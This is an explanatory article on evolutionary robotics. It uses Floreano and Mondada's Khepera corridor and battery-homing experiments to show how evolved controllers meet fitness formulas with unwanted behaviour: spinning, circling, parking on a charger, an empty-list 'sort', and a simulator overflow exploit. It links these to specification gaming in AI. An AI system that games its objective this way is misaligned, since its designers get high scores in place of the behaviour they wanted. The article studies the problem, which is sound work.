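# Evolved robots that satisfy the fitness function with the wrong behaviour

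## How robots are evolved and what the fitness function decides

Evolutionary robotics is the design of robot controllers or robot bodies by repeated selection, copying and random variation. A controller is the program or neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into commands for its motors. The experimenter starts with a population of random controllers rather than writing one by hand, gives each a short trial, and breeds the next population from those that did well. The fitness function is the formula that determines what counts as doing well. It gives each trial a single score, and controllers with higher scores leave more descendants. Some of these experiments have produced robots that scored high but behaved in ways nobody wanted.

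Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, trace the idea of evolving machines to Alan Turing, who suggested in the 1950s that mutation and selective reproduction might yield intelligent machines too difficult for a person to design. Experiments with autonomous robots began only in the early 1990s. Silva, Correia and Christensen (2016), in *Evolutionary Robotics*, credit the pioneering work to four groups, in Southern California, Lausanne, Sussex and Italy. Much of the appeal was that the experimenter has to specify little. Wahde (2007), in the course text *Evolutionary Robotics*, observes that people often know what a robot should do but not how it should do it, for instance when it should break off a task to avoid an obstacle. The experimenter can give the whole trial one score instead of judging each action, but that score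 has to cover everything the experimenter wants from the robot.

### One generation, step by step

Floreano and Mondada (1994), in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*, ran the whole evolutionary process on one small physical robot, which had to drive around a looping corridor without touching the walls. Their population was 80 lists of numbers. Each number was either the strength (weight) of one connection in a neural network or the threshold of one neuron. At the start, the computer drew all the numbers at random between −0.5 and 0.5.

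To test a list, the computer decoded it into a network with eight input neurons, one for each sensor, and two output neurons, one for each wheel. Each output neuron multiplied every input by the weight of its connection, added the products and the threshold, and passed the sum *a* through the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−*a*)). The result, between 0 and 1, set the speed of the wheel. The output neurons also received their own previous values, so the same sensor reading could lead to different movements depending on what the robot had just done.

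The network then drove the robot for 80 actions of 300 milliseconds each, or 24 seconds. Its weights stayed fixed, so it did not learn during the trial. At every step the computer calculated the fitness formula and added the result to a running total. Afterwards it sent random speeds to the wheels for five seconds to move the robot, so that the next controller would not have to start from a bad position left by the previous one. Eighty trials of 29 seconds take just under 39 minutes, which agrees with the time Floreano and Mondada report for a generation.

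The computer did the breeding. Floreano and Mondada's *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996) describes the same procedure. The computer rescaled the scores, then allotted offspring by a weighted lottery in which a controller's chances were proportional to its rescaled score. A high scorer usually received several copies and a low scorer often none. The computer paired the copies at random and, in the 1994 experiment, applied crossover to one pair in ten, cutting both lists at the same point and swapping the parts after the cut. Each number then had a one-in-five chance of mutation, which added or subtracted a random amount of up to 0.5. The 80 new lists replaced the old ones, and the next round of trials began. Good navigation appeared in fewer than 100 generations, or about 65 hours of driving.

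Most groups avoid such long sessions by running the trials in a simulator and loading only the finished controller into a real robot. According to Silva and colleagues, controllers from simulation are sometimes ineffective on the physical machine, a problem researchers call the reality gap. Wahde points out that in trials on real hardware, unless someone stands by to measure, the fitness function can use only quantities available to the robot, such as sensor readings and motor speeds. Floreano and Mondada wanted "some sort of exploration measure", but the robot could not determine where it had been. They settled for a formula built from wheel speed, straightness and distance from obstacles, and substitutions like this are often where the score begins to differ from what the experimenter wanted.

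### The Khepera and its two wheels

The robot in that corridor was a Khepera, which Mondada, Franzi and Ienne designed to be small enough for experiments on an ordinary table (*Mobile Robot Miniaturization*, 1993). It is a cylinder 55 mm across and 30 mm high, with two independently driven wheels and eight infrared proximity sensors. Six of the sensors sit on one side and two on the other, and in the corridor experiments they registered objects up to four or five centimetres away. The robot weighs 70 grams and withstood weeks of running into walls, which is unavoidable with a population of random controllers.

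The Khepera has no steering mechanism apart from the difference between its wheels. An output of 1 from the network drives a wheel forward at full speed, 0.5 stops it, and 0 drives it backward at full speed, with a maximum of 80 mm per second. If the left wheel runs at speed *L* and the right wheel at speed *R*, the centre of the robot moves forward at (*L* + *R*)/2, while the body rotates at a rate of (*R* − *L*)/*d*, where *d* is the distance between the wheels. Four combinations cover the range of movements:

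| Left wheel (mm/s) | Right wheel (mm/s) | Centre of the robot (mm/s) | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | straight line |
| 80 | 40 | 60 | arc to the right |
| 80 | 0 | 40 | tight circle around the right wheel |
| 80 | −80 | 0 | turn on the spot |

In the last row both motors run at full speed and the robot goes nowhere.

Before selection has had any effect, a two-wheeled robot tends to turn on the spot, because straight travel requires its network's two outputs to agree and those of a random network seldom do. By a rough calculation, two unrelated outputs fall on opposite sides of 0.5 about half the time. The wheels then turn in opposite directions, and the robot pivots around a point beneath its body. Floreano and Mondada observed that, apart from the best individuals, most of their early robots spent their trials rotating in place. Floreano and Keller report the same of the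 first generations in a later experiment with predator and prey robots. The simulated cleaning robots that Wahde describes began by running in circles near their starting position.

### Selection by score alone

The fitness function determines how many offspring each controller can expect. Suppose an experimenter wants a robot to tour a room and scores each controller by the distance its robot travels in a minute. Robot A tours the room, slows down for the walls and covers 4 metres. Robot B drives in a circle in the middle of the floor and also covers 4 metres. Robot C covers 2 metres and then gets stuck in a corner. If the next generation has ten places and the computer allocates them in proportion to the scores, A and B can each expect four offspring and C two. Anyone watching would call A a success and B a failure, but they score the same because the fitness function measures only distance.

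If a mutation makes B circle slightly faster, so that it covers 4.5 metres, the expected numbers of offspring become 3.8 for A, 4.3 for B and 1.9 for C. A's share of the next generation shrinks even though it drives exactly as well as before. If offspring inherit their parent's behaviour unchanged, the ratio of circling to touring robots grows by a factor of 1.125 each generation, and so more than tenfold after twenty.

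Two behaviours with equal scores are not necessarily equally likely to appear. B's circle needs only two steady outputs, one larger than the other, and the thresholds can supply those even if the sensors contribute nothing. A's tour needs connections of suitable strength from several sensors to the correct wheels. Far more lists of numbers decode into a circle than into a tour, and a random starting population probably contains a few circles already. Small changes to a network usually produce small changes in behaviour, as Floreano and Mondada note, at least when the network has no feedback connections. Mutation therefore works by short steps from whatever the population already contains, and the behaviour that takes fewer steps tends to appear first. Lehman, Clune and colleagues gathered first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers in the field for *The Surprising Creativity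 of Digital Evolution* (2018), and they also hold that satisfying a measure in an unwanted way is often simpler than doing the task.

A well-chosen formula can overcome this tendency. The Kheperas that began by rotating in place were driving smooth laps of the corridor by about the 50th generation. Wahde describes another formula, from Miglino and colleagues, who wanted a simulated robot to explore. They divided an arena 2.6 metres on each side into 10-centimetre squares and awarded one point for each square the robot had not visited before. Under that rule, robot B would stop earning points after its first lap. But a robot that always started from the same place could still score well by following a fixed route suited to that place, with no general ability to explore. Miglino and colleagues therefore tested each controller ten times from random positions. The best ones visited slightly more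 than half of the squares on average.

### Exploits, simulator faults and unexpected solutions

A loophole is a gap between the fitness function and the intended behaviour, which is whatever the experimenter wanted the robot to do, whether or not the formula measures it. An exploit is a behaviour that scores well by using a loophole or a fault in the simulator. Loopholes need not lead to exploits. Miglino and colleagues, for example, closed theirs in advance by varying the starting position.

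Lehman and colleagues give an example from software, where a program exploited the fitness function without any mechanical complications. Researchers used GenProg, an evolutionary program, to repair a faulty sorting program, and scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. The computer had executed every instruction correctly, but the tests did not require the output to contain the numbers being sorted.

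High scores can also come from errors in simulated physics. Lehman and colleagues describe how Robert Feldt tried in 1997 to evolve control software for a brake that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The scoring sensibly favoured low mechanical stress on the aircraft and its pilot. Some of the evolved controllers applied a force so large that the number no longer fitted into the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulator then registered no stress, and the controller received a perfect score. Rewriting the fitness function would not have addressed the error, which lay in the calculation of the force. A practical way to tell the two kinds of exploit apart is to ask whether the behaviour would keep its score if the physics were exact. The brake controllers would lose theirs, unlike the empty list.

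The test does not settle every case. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms as the fitness function. The search placed all the atoms at a single point. Lehman and colleagues list this among the misspecified fitness functions, though it would fit just as well among the simulator faults, because the physical model was also the fitness function.

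Both kinds of exploit fall under the broader term "specification gaming", which comes from later work on AI. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behaviour that meets the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. DeepMind also published the post on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter draws a similar line between the two kinds. The commenter attributes failure to capture the task to the design of the objective, and mistaken assumptions about the environment to its implementation.

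In many surprising results, the robot does what the experimenter wanted in a way nobody had planned, without any exploit. One of two such results in the corridor experiment was the direction the robots drove. The Khepera is round, its wheels turn equally well both ways, and the fitness function favoured neither direction. Even so, the successful robots in every run drove with the six-sensor side in front. Those that drove the other way tended to get stuck in corners and left few descendants.

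The robots were also surprisingly slow. The formula rewarded fast wheels, but the best robots levelled off at 48 mm per second out of a possible 80, even when Floreano and Mondada continued the run to 200 generations. (Floreano's later accounts variously put the figure at about three quarters and about half of the maximum.) Floreano and Mondada attribute this to the 300-millisecond interval between sensor updates. At full speed a Khepera covers 24 mm in that time, and in a corridor 8 to 12 cm wide it has at most 65 mm to spare, counting both sides together. Floreano and Keller report that the experimenters checked this explanation by artificially raising the speed, and the robots then hit the walls far more often.

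## Why spinning in place can score well

In the corridor experiment, Floreano and Mondada scored every step of a trial by the formula

Φ = V(1 − √Δv)(1 − i)

and the controller's score was the average of Φ over the whole trial. V is the average rotation speed of the two wheels. Δv is the difference between their signed speeds, which are positive for one direction of rotation and negative for the other; only the size of the difference counts. The last variable, i, is the activation of whichever proximity sensor is most active at that moment, so it stays near 0 in open space and rises as the robot approaches a wall. Each variable runs from 0 to 1, and therefore Φ does too. Because the formula multiplies its three factors, a zero in any of them cancels the other two.

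This formula alone is enough to work out which movements earn a high score. The easiest way is to start with V and then consider the other factors one at a time.

### From one factor to three

If the score were V alone, every robot with both wheels at full speed would get 1, whether the wheels turned the same way or opposite ways. *Reducing Human Design and Increasing Adaptability in Evolutionary Robotics*, Floreano's survey of experiments by himself and his colleagues, confirms that V ignores the direction of rotation. A robot spinning in place can keep that score indefinitely, but one driving straight ahead would soon reach a wall. At 80 mm per second, it would cross the full 80 cm of the arena in ten seconds, less than half of a trial, and V drops close to zero when a robot gets stuck.

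Multiplying by (1 − i) lowers the score near walls, so the highest score goes to a robot whose wheels run at full speed at the point farthest from any wall. A robot that spins there earns that score at every step. A robot that travels has to pass through tighter places, where i is larger, so on average it cannot do better, apart from small differences that depend on which way its sensors face. The Khepera's round body also helps, because turning brings no part of it closer to a wall. Floreano also concludes that without the straightness factor, a robot could easily get the maximum by spinning fast in a clear place. He adds that without V, a robot could get the maximum by standing still far from the walls, and that without (1 − i), evolution would produce robots that drive straight at full speed until they crash.

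The factor (1 − √Δv) equals 1 when the wheels turn at the same speed in the same direction, and 0 when they turn at full speed in opposite directions. With this factor, Φ reaches 1 only when the robot drives fast and straight through open space. Forward and backward driving score equally, so the formula has two equal maxima. The corridor was so narrow that some sensor was slightly active most of the time, so no robot could stay at either maximum there. Floreano and Mondada describe the best attainable result as a balance, since no factor can reach its maximum without lowering another.

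Another way to exclude spinning would have been to define V as |*l* + *r*|/2, the size of the signed average of the left and right wheel speeds *l* and *r*, which is zero when a robot spins on the spot. But the signed and unsigned averages differ only when the wheels turn in opposite directions, so this change would not have stopped robots from driving in a circle with both wheels going forward.

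Spinning in place can score well even when the controller isn't a neural network. In *Real Time Control of a Khepera Robot using Genetic Programming*, Nordin and Banzhaf (1997) evolved computer programs instead of lists of weights. Scoring such programs by V(1 − i) would leave the same loophole open, because the formula contains only wheel speeds and a sensor reading.

### Scores for particular wheel speeds

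The calculations here use wheel speeds from −1 (full speed backward) to 1 (full speed forward), with V = (|*l*| + |*r*|)/2, Δv = |*l* − *r*|/2 and i = 0. This scaling is an assumption, since Floreano and Mondada specify only that V, Δv and i each lie between 0 and 1. The circle sizes assume wheels 50 mm apart, an approximate figure for a robot 55 mm across.

| *l* | *r* | Path of the robot's centre | Δv | V(1 − i) | V(1 − Δv)(1 − i) | Full formula |
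|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | straight line | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | circle 95 cm across | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.5 | circle 15 cm across | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | circle 5 cm across | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1 | −1 | none (spin on the spot) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Spinning and straight driving tie for first place under V(1 − i), but under the full formula straight driving scores highest and spinning lowest. A wall within range lowers all the scores in proportion to the strongest sensor reading, without changing their order. If that reading were 0.4 throughout, every entry in the last three columns would fall by 40 per cent.

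The column with (1 − Δv) shows the scores without the square root. The full-speed spin scores zero either way, but the root lowers the scores of gentle arcs. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, and for small numbers it is many times larger. The root of 0.05, for example, is about 0.22. A robot on the 95 cm circle therefore loses about a quarter of the maximum score, whereas it would lose a tenth without the root. Without the root, a robot that drifts slightly to one side would score nearly as much as one that drives straight, and would leave nearly as many offspring.

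The square root also affects how a robot should turn. Compare two robots that turn through the same angle in four steps. One drives with wheel speeds of 1 and 0.5 throughout and averages 0.375. The other drives straight for three steps, turns on the spot for one, and averages 0.75, twice as much. Without the square root, the averages would be 0.56 and 0.75, so the second robot would score only a third more. In an arena with walls, the formula therefore favours straight runs broken by short, sharp turns.

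Spinning in place scores zero only at full speed. If the wheels turn in opposite directions at a fraction *s* of full speed, V and Δv both equal *s*, and Φ is *s*(1 − √*s*). This is highest when *s* is 4/9, where Φ is 4/27, or about 0.15. A robot that spins at a little under half speed would score about as much as one that drives straight at 12 mm per second.

That result is hard to reconcile with the first generations, when the best robots crept straight ahead at about 2 mm per second and most of the others rotated in place. Creeping at that speed earns at most 0.025. On the scaling assumed here, any spin between about 3 and 95 per cent of full speed would earn more at the same distance from the walls. The spinning robots may have been closer to the walls, or Floreano and Mondada may have scaled the variables in a way that penalised rotation more heavily. The order of the rows in the table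 is more reliable than the exact decimals.

Floreano's 2005 tutorial slides, *Evolutionary robotics*, abbreviate the formula to a product of V, Δv and a sensor factor, where Δv presumably stands for the whole straightness factor. Implemented literally, this version would give the top score to a robot spinning at full speed and zero to one driving straight.

The table ranks movements by score but doesn't show which of them will evolve. Floreano and Mondada point out that the genetic algorithm does not search the surface obtained by plotting Φ against the two wheel speeds. The algorithm varied the 20 numbers that made up a network, and the wheel speeds depended on both those numbers and what the sensors picked up in that corridor.

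### The circles that evolved under V(1 − i)

Spinning in place was a prediction, and the behaviour that evolved on the physical robot was a little different. In *Evolution of neural control structures*, an overview of three experiments with the Khepera, Mondada and Floreano write that they began with V(1 − i) because it seemed the best indicator of the behaviour they wanted. The robots evolved to drive in circles slightly smaller than the largest open space in the arena. Their wheels ran fast and they rarely hit anything, which Mondada and Floreano call "very smart", but this was not navigation, so they added the penalty on turning. They tried several versions before settling on the square root.

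Their account is one paragraph long and doesn't include the number of runs, any scores or a plot of the robot's path. But it comes from the people who ran the robots, and it explains why the formula contains the odd factor (1 − √Δv). It is good evidence that a Khepera evolved to exploit V(1 − i) by circling, but no evidence that one evolved to spin on the spot.

In open space, spinning scores higher on V(1 − i) than circling does. On a circle of radius *R*, with the outer wheel at full speed and the wheels a distance *d* apart, V equals *R*/(*R* + *d*/2), which is always less than the 1 that a spinning robot gets. A circle that nearly fills the open space also takes the robot closer to the walls. Mondada and Floreano do not discuss why evolution produced circling instead. One likely reason is the starting position. A spinning robot stays where the five seconds of random driving left it, and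 if that is beside a wall, its score remains low for the whole trial. A robot that curves and also veers away from walls soon reaches open space from most starting points.

Alternatively, V may have been a signed average in those preliminary runs. Spinning would then have scored zero, and V would have grown with the radius of the circle, making the largest circles the arena allowed an excellent solution. Floreano's description of V as independent of the direction of rotation is evidence against this explanation, but he was describing the final formula.

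Leaving the sensors aside, circling in the corridor scores almost as well as navigating it under V(1 − i), and circling is much easier to evolve. In a stretch 12 cm wide, the centre of a Khepera can follow a circle up to 65 mm across without the body touching the walls. With the outer wheel at full speed, V is then about 0.57. The robots that later learned to navigate drove at 48 mm per second, which makes V equal to 0.6 on a straight stretch. The straightness factor lowers the score for circling to about 0.19 but leaves straight driving at 0.6.

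### Navigation under the full formula

With the full formula, the robots did learn to navigate. Floreano and Mondada report averages over three runs. For the best robot in each generation, straightness was high and speed very low at first. The sensor factor fluctuated between generations because the robots could not yet tell a wall from an empty space and depended on a lucky starting point. By about generation 50 the three factors had settled into a balance, and over the next 50 generations only the speed increased.

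V alone would have rewarded full speed. Mondada and Floreano attribute the robots' moderate cruising speed to the factor (1 − i), which penalised robots that drove too fast for their sensors and came too close to the walls.

The formula also explains, though less directly, why the robots that drove with their two-sensor side in front disappeared. When such a robot got stuck in a corner that its sensors did not detect, (1 − i) would have stayed high. According to Floreano, these robots lost their score because V fell close to zero. This suggests that the computer calculated V from the actual rotation of the wheels. If it had used the speeds that the network commanded, a robot pushing against an undetected wall could have kept scoring highly.

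Floreano and Mondada also compared the evolved robots with a Braitenberg vehicle, a simple hand-designed controller in which each sensor speeds up the motor on its own side and slows down the other. The vehicle avoided most obstacles, but it stopped when sensors on both sides were equally active, as in a symmetrical corner. The best evolved robots never got trapped there, because feedback connections in their networks broke the tie. The formula had no term for corners, but a robot that stops in one scores zero from then on.

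The evolved behaviour worked in a range of conditions. Floreano and Mondada tested some of the best controllers from the last generations among objects of different shapes, colours and textures, in full sunlight and under various lamps, and on other Kheperas whose sensors responded slightly differently. In all these tests, the robots drove around without touching anything. Each had a preferred turning direction, which depended on the starting conditions of its run, but could turn the other way when the surroundings required it.

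Φ does not measure progress along the corridor. A trial was also too short for a lap, since a robot moving at 48 mm per second covers about 1.15 metres in 24 seconds and a lap along the middle of the corridor is roughly 2 metres. Fast, straight driving amounted to exploration because the corridor was a narrow closed loop, where a robot that keeps moving and seldom turns can do little except go round. The same formula would be much easier to exploit in a large empty room. A robot driving in a circle 2 metres across, with its outer wheel at full speed and no wall in range, would score about 0.82, well above the 0.6 that the evolved robots could score on a straight stretch.

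### A hobbyist's circles under the full formula

Something like this seems to have happened to thrandell, an amateur who used the full formula while trying to repeat the corridor experiment on a physical robot. Thrandell described the attempt in a hobbyists' forum thread, *Genetic Evolution of a Neural Network Driven Robot*, started around the end of 2023. A few controllers drove round the arena, but the scores did not rise consistently over 30 generations. Another member, Inq, had written a simulator for the same task and found that most of the controllers drove in circles without any real contact with the walls.

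Inq then penalised gentle arcs even more steeply by replacing the square root of Δv with Δv to the power 0.2. On the scaling used in the table, this lowers the score of the 95 cm circle from 0.74 to 0.43. Inq also added a bias input to the network. Some controllers drove straighter, but the scores still did not match the behaviour Inq wanted. In one run, the highest-scoring controller reached 0.322 in generation 27, while a controller from generation 15 that behaved more as Inq had hoped scored 0.312, and its line died out. Inq then timed all 8,000 controllers from that run around a set of markers near the corners of the arena and inspected the successful ones by eye. The one Inq preferred came from generation 9, scored only 0.2193, and still had a strong bias to the left.

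These observations come from an amateur's home-made simulator, and the formula may not be the only cause of the circling. Inq noticed that the scores within a generation were so close that the best controller might be only 5 per cent more likely to reproduce than the worst. Floreano and Mondada rescaled their scores before assigning offspring, which can widen such small differences. With selection as weak as Inq describes, circling could persist because random networks produce it so often.

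## What happened when a real robot was given a recharging area

Floreano and Mondada knew from the circling runs that V(1 − i) did not make a Khepera navigate, but they deliberately returned to it in the homing experiment they published in 1996, dropping the penalty on turning. They also gave the robot a battery that ran down and put a recharging area in one corner of the arena. The formula had no term for the battery, the recharging area or the route to it. They wanted to find out whether changing the robot and its surroundings could produce complex behaviour that the formula did not specify.

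### The arena, the battery and the score

The arena measured 40 by 45 cm. A 25 cm tower in one corner held 15 small lamps, the only light in the room. Floreano and Mondada painted a sector of the floor beneath it black, with a radius of about 8 cm, to represent the platform of a real charger that was still under construction. As soon as the robot passed over the black paint, the computer reset the robot's battery to full.

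The battery existed only in software. It lost a fixed amount of charge at every step, and when full it lasted 50 steps of 380 milliseconds, or 19 seconds. The Khepera's own battery runs for about 40 minutes and takes another 30 to recharge. Floreano and Mondada estimated that with that battery, the experiment would have taken about six years instead of ten days.

Besides the eight proximity sensors it used in the corridor, the robot needed two sensors for ambient light, a sensor underneath to distinguish black floor from grey, and a reading of its battery level. These 12 inputs fed five hidden neurons with feedback connections, which drove the two wheels. A list of 102 numbers described each network, and the population contained 100 such lists.

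Every robot began with a full battery. Its trial ended when the battery was empty or after 150 steps (just under a minute), whichever came first. At each step outside the black charging area, the computer added V(1 − i) to the robot's total. At the end, it divided the total by 150, even if the robot had lasted only 50 steps. A longer life could therefore raise the score, but only if the robot spent the extra time driving outside the charging area.

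### What spinning, parking and homing could earn

Floreano and Mondada foresaw both of the obvious wrong behaviours. They wrote that without the penalty on turning, a robot could do reasonably well "by simply spinning in a place far from the walls", and they named circling at full speed in the centre of the arena as another possible strategy. They also allowed for robots that stayed on the charger. Robots gained no fitness there, and a limit of 150 steps ended the trials of those that stayed or kept returning, which could otherwise have continued indefinitely.

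They did not work out what each behaviour would score, but the calculation is short. A perfect spinner in open space has V = 1 and i = 0 for the 50 steps of its first charge, so it scores 50/150, or about 0.33. A robot that stays on the charger runs for all 150 steps and scores 0. Floreano and Mondada used the highest feasible speed and the layout of the arena to calculate a score of 0.7 for the best possible robot. Homing, their term for periodically returning to the charger, could therefore score about twice as much as perfect spinning.

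A robot that drove in circles would have died after 50 steps, as a spinning one would, because even the largest circle that fits between the walls passes about 11 cm from the corner, outside the black sector.

A robot has to recharge at least twice to live for 150 steps, and it then beats the perfect spinner if it averages more than 0.33 per step. A robot can also beat the spinner partly by luck. At full speed, a Khepera covers about 1.5 metres on one charge, more than three lengths of the arena, so a robot that drives from wall to wall has several chances to cross the black corner. For example, a robot that averages 0.6 per step and crosses the corner by accident at step 40 lives for 90 steps and scores 0.36, slightly more than any spinner. Selection could therefore favour robots that crossed the corner by accident long before any robot could steer to the charger, which may be why spinning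 did not take over.

The charger's position also mattered. Floreano and Mondada remarked that they hardly needed to withhold points on the black area, because its small size and the nearby walls kept robots' scores there close to zero anyway. If the floor sensor sits at the robot's centre, a Khepera on the black paint always has a wall within about 3 cm of its body, well inside the range of its proximity sensors. But a round robot can spin at full speed even in a corner, so the walls do not explain why V was also close to zero. The remark describes the robots they observed, and one that was better at spinning might have scored higher there.

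V(1 − i) would have rewarded staying on the charger if the charger had been in open space and steps on it had counted. A robot spinning on the black paint would then have earned 1 at each of the 150 steps, for a score of 1.0, compared with 0.7 for homing. Not counting steps on the charger would have prevented this, but the robot could still have driven in a circle that crossed the charger's edge, recharging on every lap. On a circle 24 cm across, with the outer wheel at full speed, V is about 0.83, and in the middle of this arena the walls would be just out of sensor range. If a tenth of each lap lay on the black paint, the robot would score about 0.75, still more than for homing. These idealised figures assume a robot that never drifts and always reaches the top speed the formula allows.

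### The robot that evolved in ten days

Floreano and Mondada left the Khepera in the dark room for ten days and went in only to replace burned-out lamps. Each generation took about 45 minutes at first and longer later, as more robots found the charger and extended their trials. The average and best scores rose steadily over 240 generations. According to Mondada and Floreano, the lifespan of the best robots reached the 150-step limit after 150 generations.

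During roughly the last 90 generations, the robots spent less and less time on the charger, so some of the earlier ones must have stayed longer than they needed to. This is the closest thing to parking in the published results. Neither spinning nor parking appears among the final results. Floreano and Mondada warned that the curves did not allow precise conclusions about behaviour, so they tested the best robot of the last generation in detail.

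When they placed this robot on the black area, it left quickly. It crossed the arena in long, slightly curved lines, mostly driving backward at nearly full speed, and turned right whenever it met a wall. It returned to the charger when its battery was down to about a tenth, with enough charge left for five steps, or less than two seconds. It stayed only long enough to turn round and leave, and spent about 90 per cent of its time outside the charging area. Although V(1 − i) does not penalise spinning, the robot spun only to make its sharpest turns at the walls.

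The accounts differ on how much charge was left. Floreano's *Evolutionary Re-Adaptation of Neurocontrollers in Changing Environments* gives about 2 per cent on arrival, which is one step. Floreano and Mattiussi's lecture slides, *Evolution of Neurocontrollers*, give 10 per cent. A full charge lasts only 50 steps, so the figures are four steps apart. They may come from different trials or from slightly different moments on the way back.

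Further tests showed that the robot's behaviour depended on its battery level. Floreano and Mondada started it from four places at equal distances from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the black area, and with six steps left it drove straight there. When they switched off the lamps, it drove much as before until it had 18 steps left, about a third of a full charge, and then began to circle in the middle of the arena, probably in search of the light. In normal conditions, the robot also seemed to start planning its return at about that level, before its last turn at a wall. The activity of one hidden neuron rose from then until the robot reached the charger.

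A robot can also return to the charger in time without monitoring its battery. Seth, in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity*, repeated the experiment in a simulator with either a lot of random noise in the sensors and movements or very little, and analysed six robots of each kind. The robots from the low-noise runs drove in straight lines and turned at walls, and in a predictable arena this route happened to bring them back to the charger. Their behaviour stayed much the same when he removed the light or the black paint. When he removed the walls, the low-noise robot he tested reached the charger only once in a series of trials. The robots from the noisy runs searched for the charger or the light when either was missing, as the physical robot had done.

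Both kinds scored equally high, so the fitness function did not distinguish a robot that kept track of its battery from one with a convenient route. Controllers from the noisy runs worked on real Kheperas, but the others did not work well. Seth's results are little evidence about spinning, however, because he describes V as the average wheel speed "taken as a vector", so a robot spinning on the spot would score no points.

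### Dead chargers, moved lamps and obstacles

In one test, Floreano disabled the recharging, so the physical robot's battery kept running down while it was on the black paint of the charging area. The robot stayed there and explored the area until its energy ran out. Mondada and Floreano saw much the same when they removed the black paint. The robot normally left once its battery was full, and in these tests the battery never filled. A casual observer might mistake this behaviour for the parking that the experimenters had foreseen.

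The robot depended on the light tower to find the charger. When Floreano moved the tower to another corner and left the charger where it was, the robot drove to the light and stayed near it until its battery ran out. He then continued the evolution from generation 240 with the tower in each of the other three corners. Even in the slower cases, evolving a robot that performed as well as the original took only about 20 generations.

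Even in the original arena, the best robot missed the charger from a few starting positions and directions, usually by a few millimetres and at most by 3 cm. If it was already moving, the feedback connections in its network allowed it to reach the charger from the same places. Floreano and Mondada also repeated the experiment with different initial weights, and this time the robots reached a similar level in 150 generations.

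Obstacles caused much more trouble. When Floreano and Mondada put small round objects into the arena from the start, the robots never learned to return to the charger regularly. They then tried adding the objects only after the robots had learned to find it. After almost 1,000 hours, even the best robots reached the charger from only a very few starting positions. Floreano and Mondada conceded that this raised a serious question about whether their method would work in harsher environments. One likely reason is that with objects on the floor, robots cross the charger by accident less often, so selection has fewer chances to favour those that recharge.

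### Survival or battery level as the score

Floreano and Mondada suggested removing the fitness function, so that the robots that lived longest would reproduce, but they do not report trying it. Under their rules, staying on the charger would then be optimal, because a parked robot lives for the maximum of 150 steps. A homing robot would live that long only if it never missed the charger.

Parking would also be much easier to evolve. The robot has to reach the black area once, by any route, and then needs only a connection from the floor sensor that stops the wheels or turns them in opposite directions. Homing also requires it to leave, monitor the battery and find the way back. A higher limit would only increase the advantage of parking, since a homing robot risks running out of battery on every trip.

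If the score were the average battery level, parking would get the highest score. A parked robot's battery stays full, so its average is 1. A homing robot's battery falls steadily from 1 to about 0.1 before each return, so its average is about 0.55. The table compares the behaviours under four possible scores. All the entries are calculated from the 1996 rules, except the 0.7, which is Floreano and Mondada's estimate of the maximum.

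| Behaviour | V(1 − i), as used in 1996 | V(1 − i), charger in open space and points counted on it | Steps survived | Average battery level over 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning away from the charger | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50 | 0.17 |
| Spinning on the charger | 0 | 1.0 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Standing still on the charger | 0 | 0 | 150 | 1.0 |
| Homing | up to 0.7 | about 0.7 | 150 | 0.55 |

Homing comes first only in the column for the rules that Floreano and Mondada used. Energy can still be a good measure in other experiments. *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (2011) describes the need for energy as "a perfect example of natural fitness", since robots that fail to find enough of it die. Whether such a measure rewards parking depends on how the energy is supplied. In *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (2018),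 each robot's fitness was its energy balance compared with that of its neighbours. The robots gained energy by driving over tokens and lost it by moving and communicating. There was no fixed charger, and a robot that stayed in one place would have collected nothing after its first token.

### Robots that did stay at the charger

There appears to be no documented case of a physical robot that evolved to stay on a working charger. The known cases come from simulations, and in most of them the behaviour was not a high-scoring exploit.

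In *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013) put five simulated robots with identical controllers into an arena 3 metres square, with a charging station in the middle that held only one robot at a time. A full charge was 1,000 units of energy, and a robot used 5 units per second when standing still and 10 at full speed. The fitness function was 0.9 times the fraction of robots alive at the end plus 0.1 times their average energy level, measured as a fraction of a full battery. The robots were meant to take turns charging.

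Evolution came close to the maximum score in 10 of the 30 runs, but in another 10 it never produced a controller that kept even one robot alive consistently. Gomes and colleagues found two patterns in the low-scoring runs. In one, the robots moved slowly in small circles until one detected the station. That robot occupied the station and stayed to the end, while the rest died. In the other, all the robots stood almost still from the beginning, which saved energy but left them little chance of finding the station. Gomes and colleagues do not report how many runs showed each pattern.

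The swarm whose robot occupied the station scored badly, so that robot did not exploit the fitness function in the usual sense. With one survivor out of five, the first term is 0.18 and the total is only a little over 0.2, compared with a practical maximum of about 0.98. Gomes and colleagues call the behaviour a local maximum, meaning that small changes to the controller make the score worse even though a much better solution exists. For example, a robot that gives up the station before it can reliably find its way back may die along with the others. The same formula would give a nearly maximal score to a single robot that parked in a station of its own, so parking failed here only because four other robots needed the station.

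The robots were capable of sharing. Gomes and colleagues also ran the experiment with novelty search, a method that selects controllers that behave differently from earlier ones instead of those with high fitness scores. When they measured novelty by the number of survivors and their average energy, four or five robots survived in the best solutions. The fitness function had evidently held evolution back in the failed runs by giving small rewards for behaviour that did not lead to better solutions.

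*Evolving Symbolic Controllers* (Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2003) describes a simulated remake of the homing experiment. The simulated Khepera robot's battery lasted 285 steps and took 100 steps on the charger to recharge fully. The charger was moved to a random place for each trial and marked only with a light. The score rose with forward speed, but only outside the recharging area. Most of the controllers that set the wheel speeds or basic movements directly seemed to stay close to the charger and enter it at random. This was a loophole, because the task was meant to combine recharging with exploration but the formula did not measure how far the robot went.
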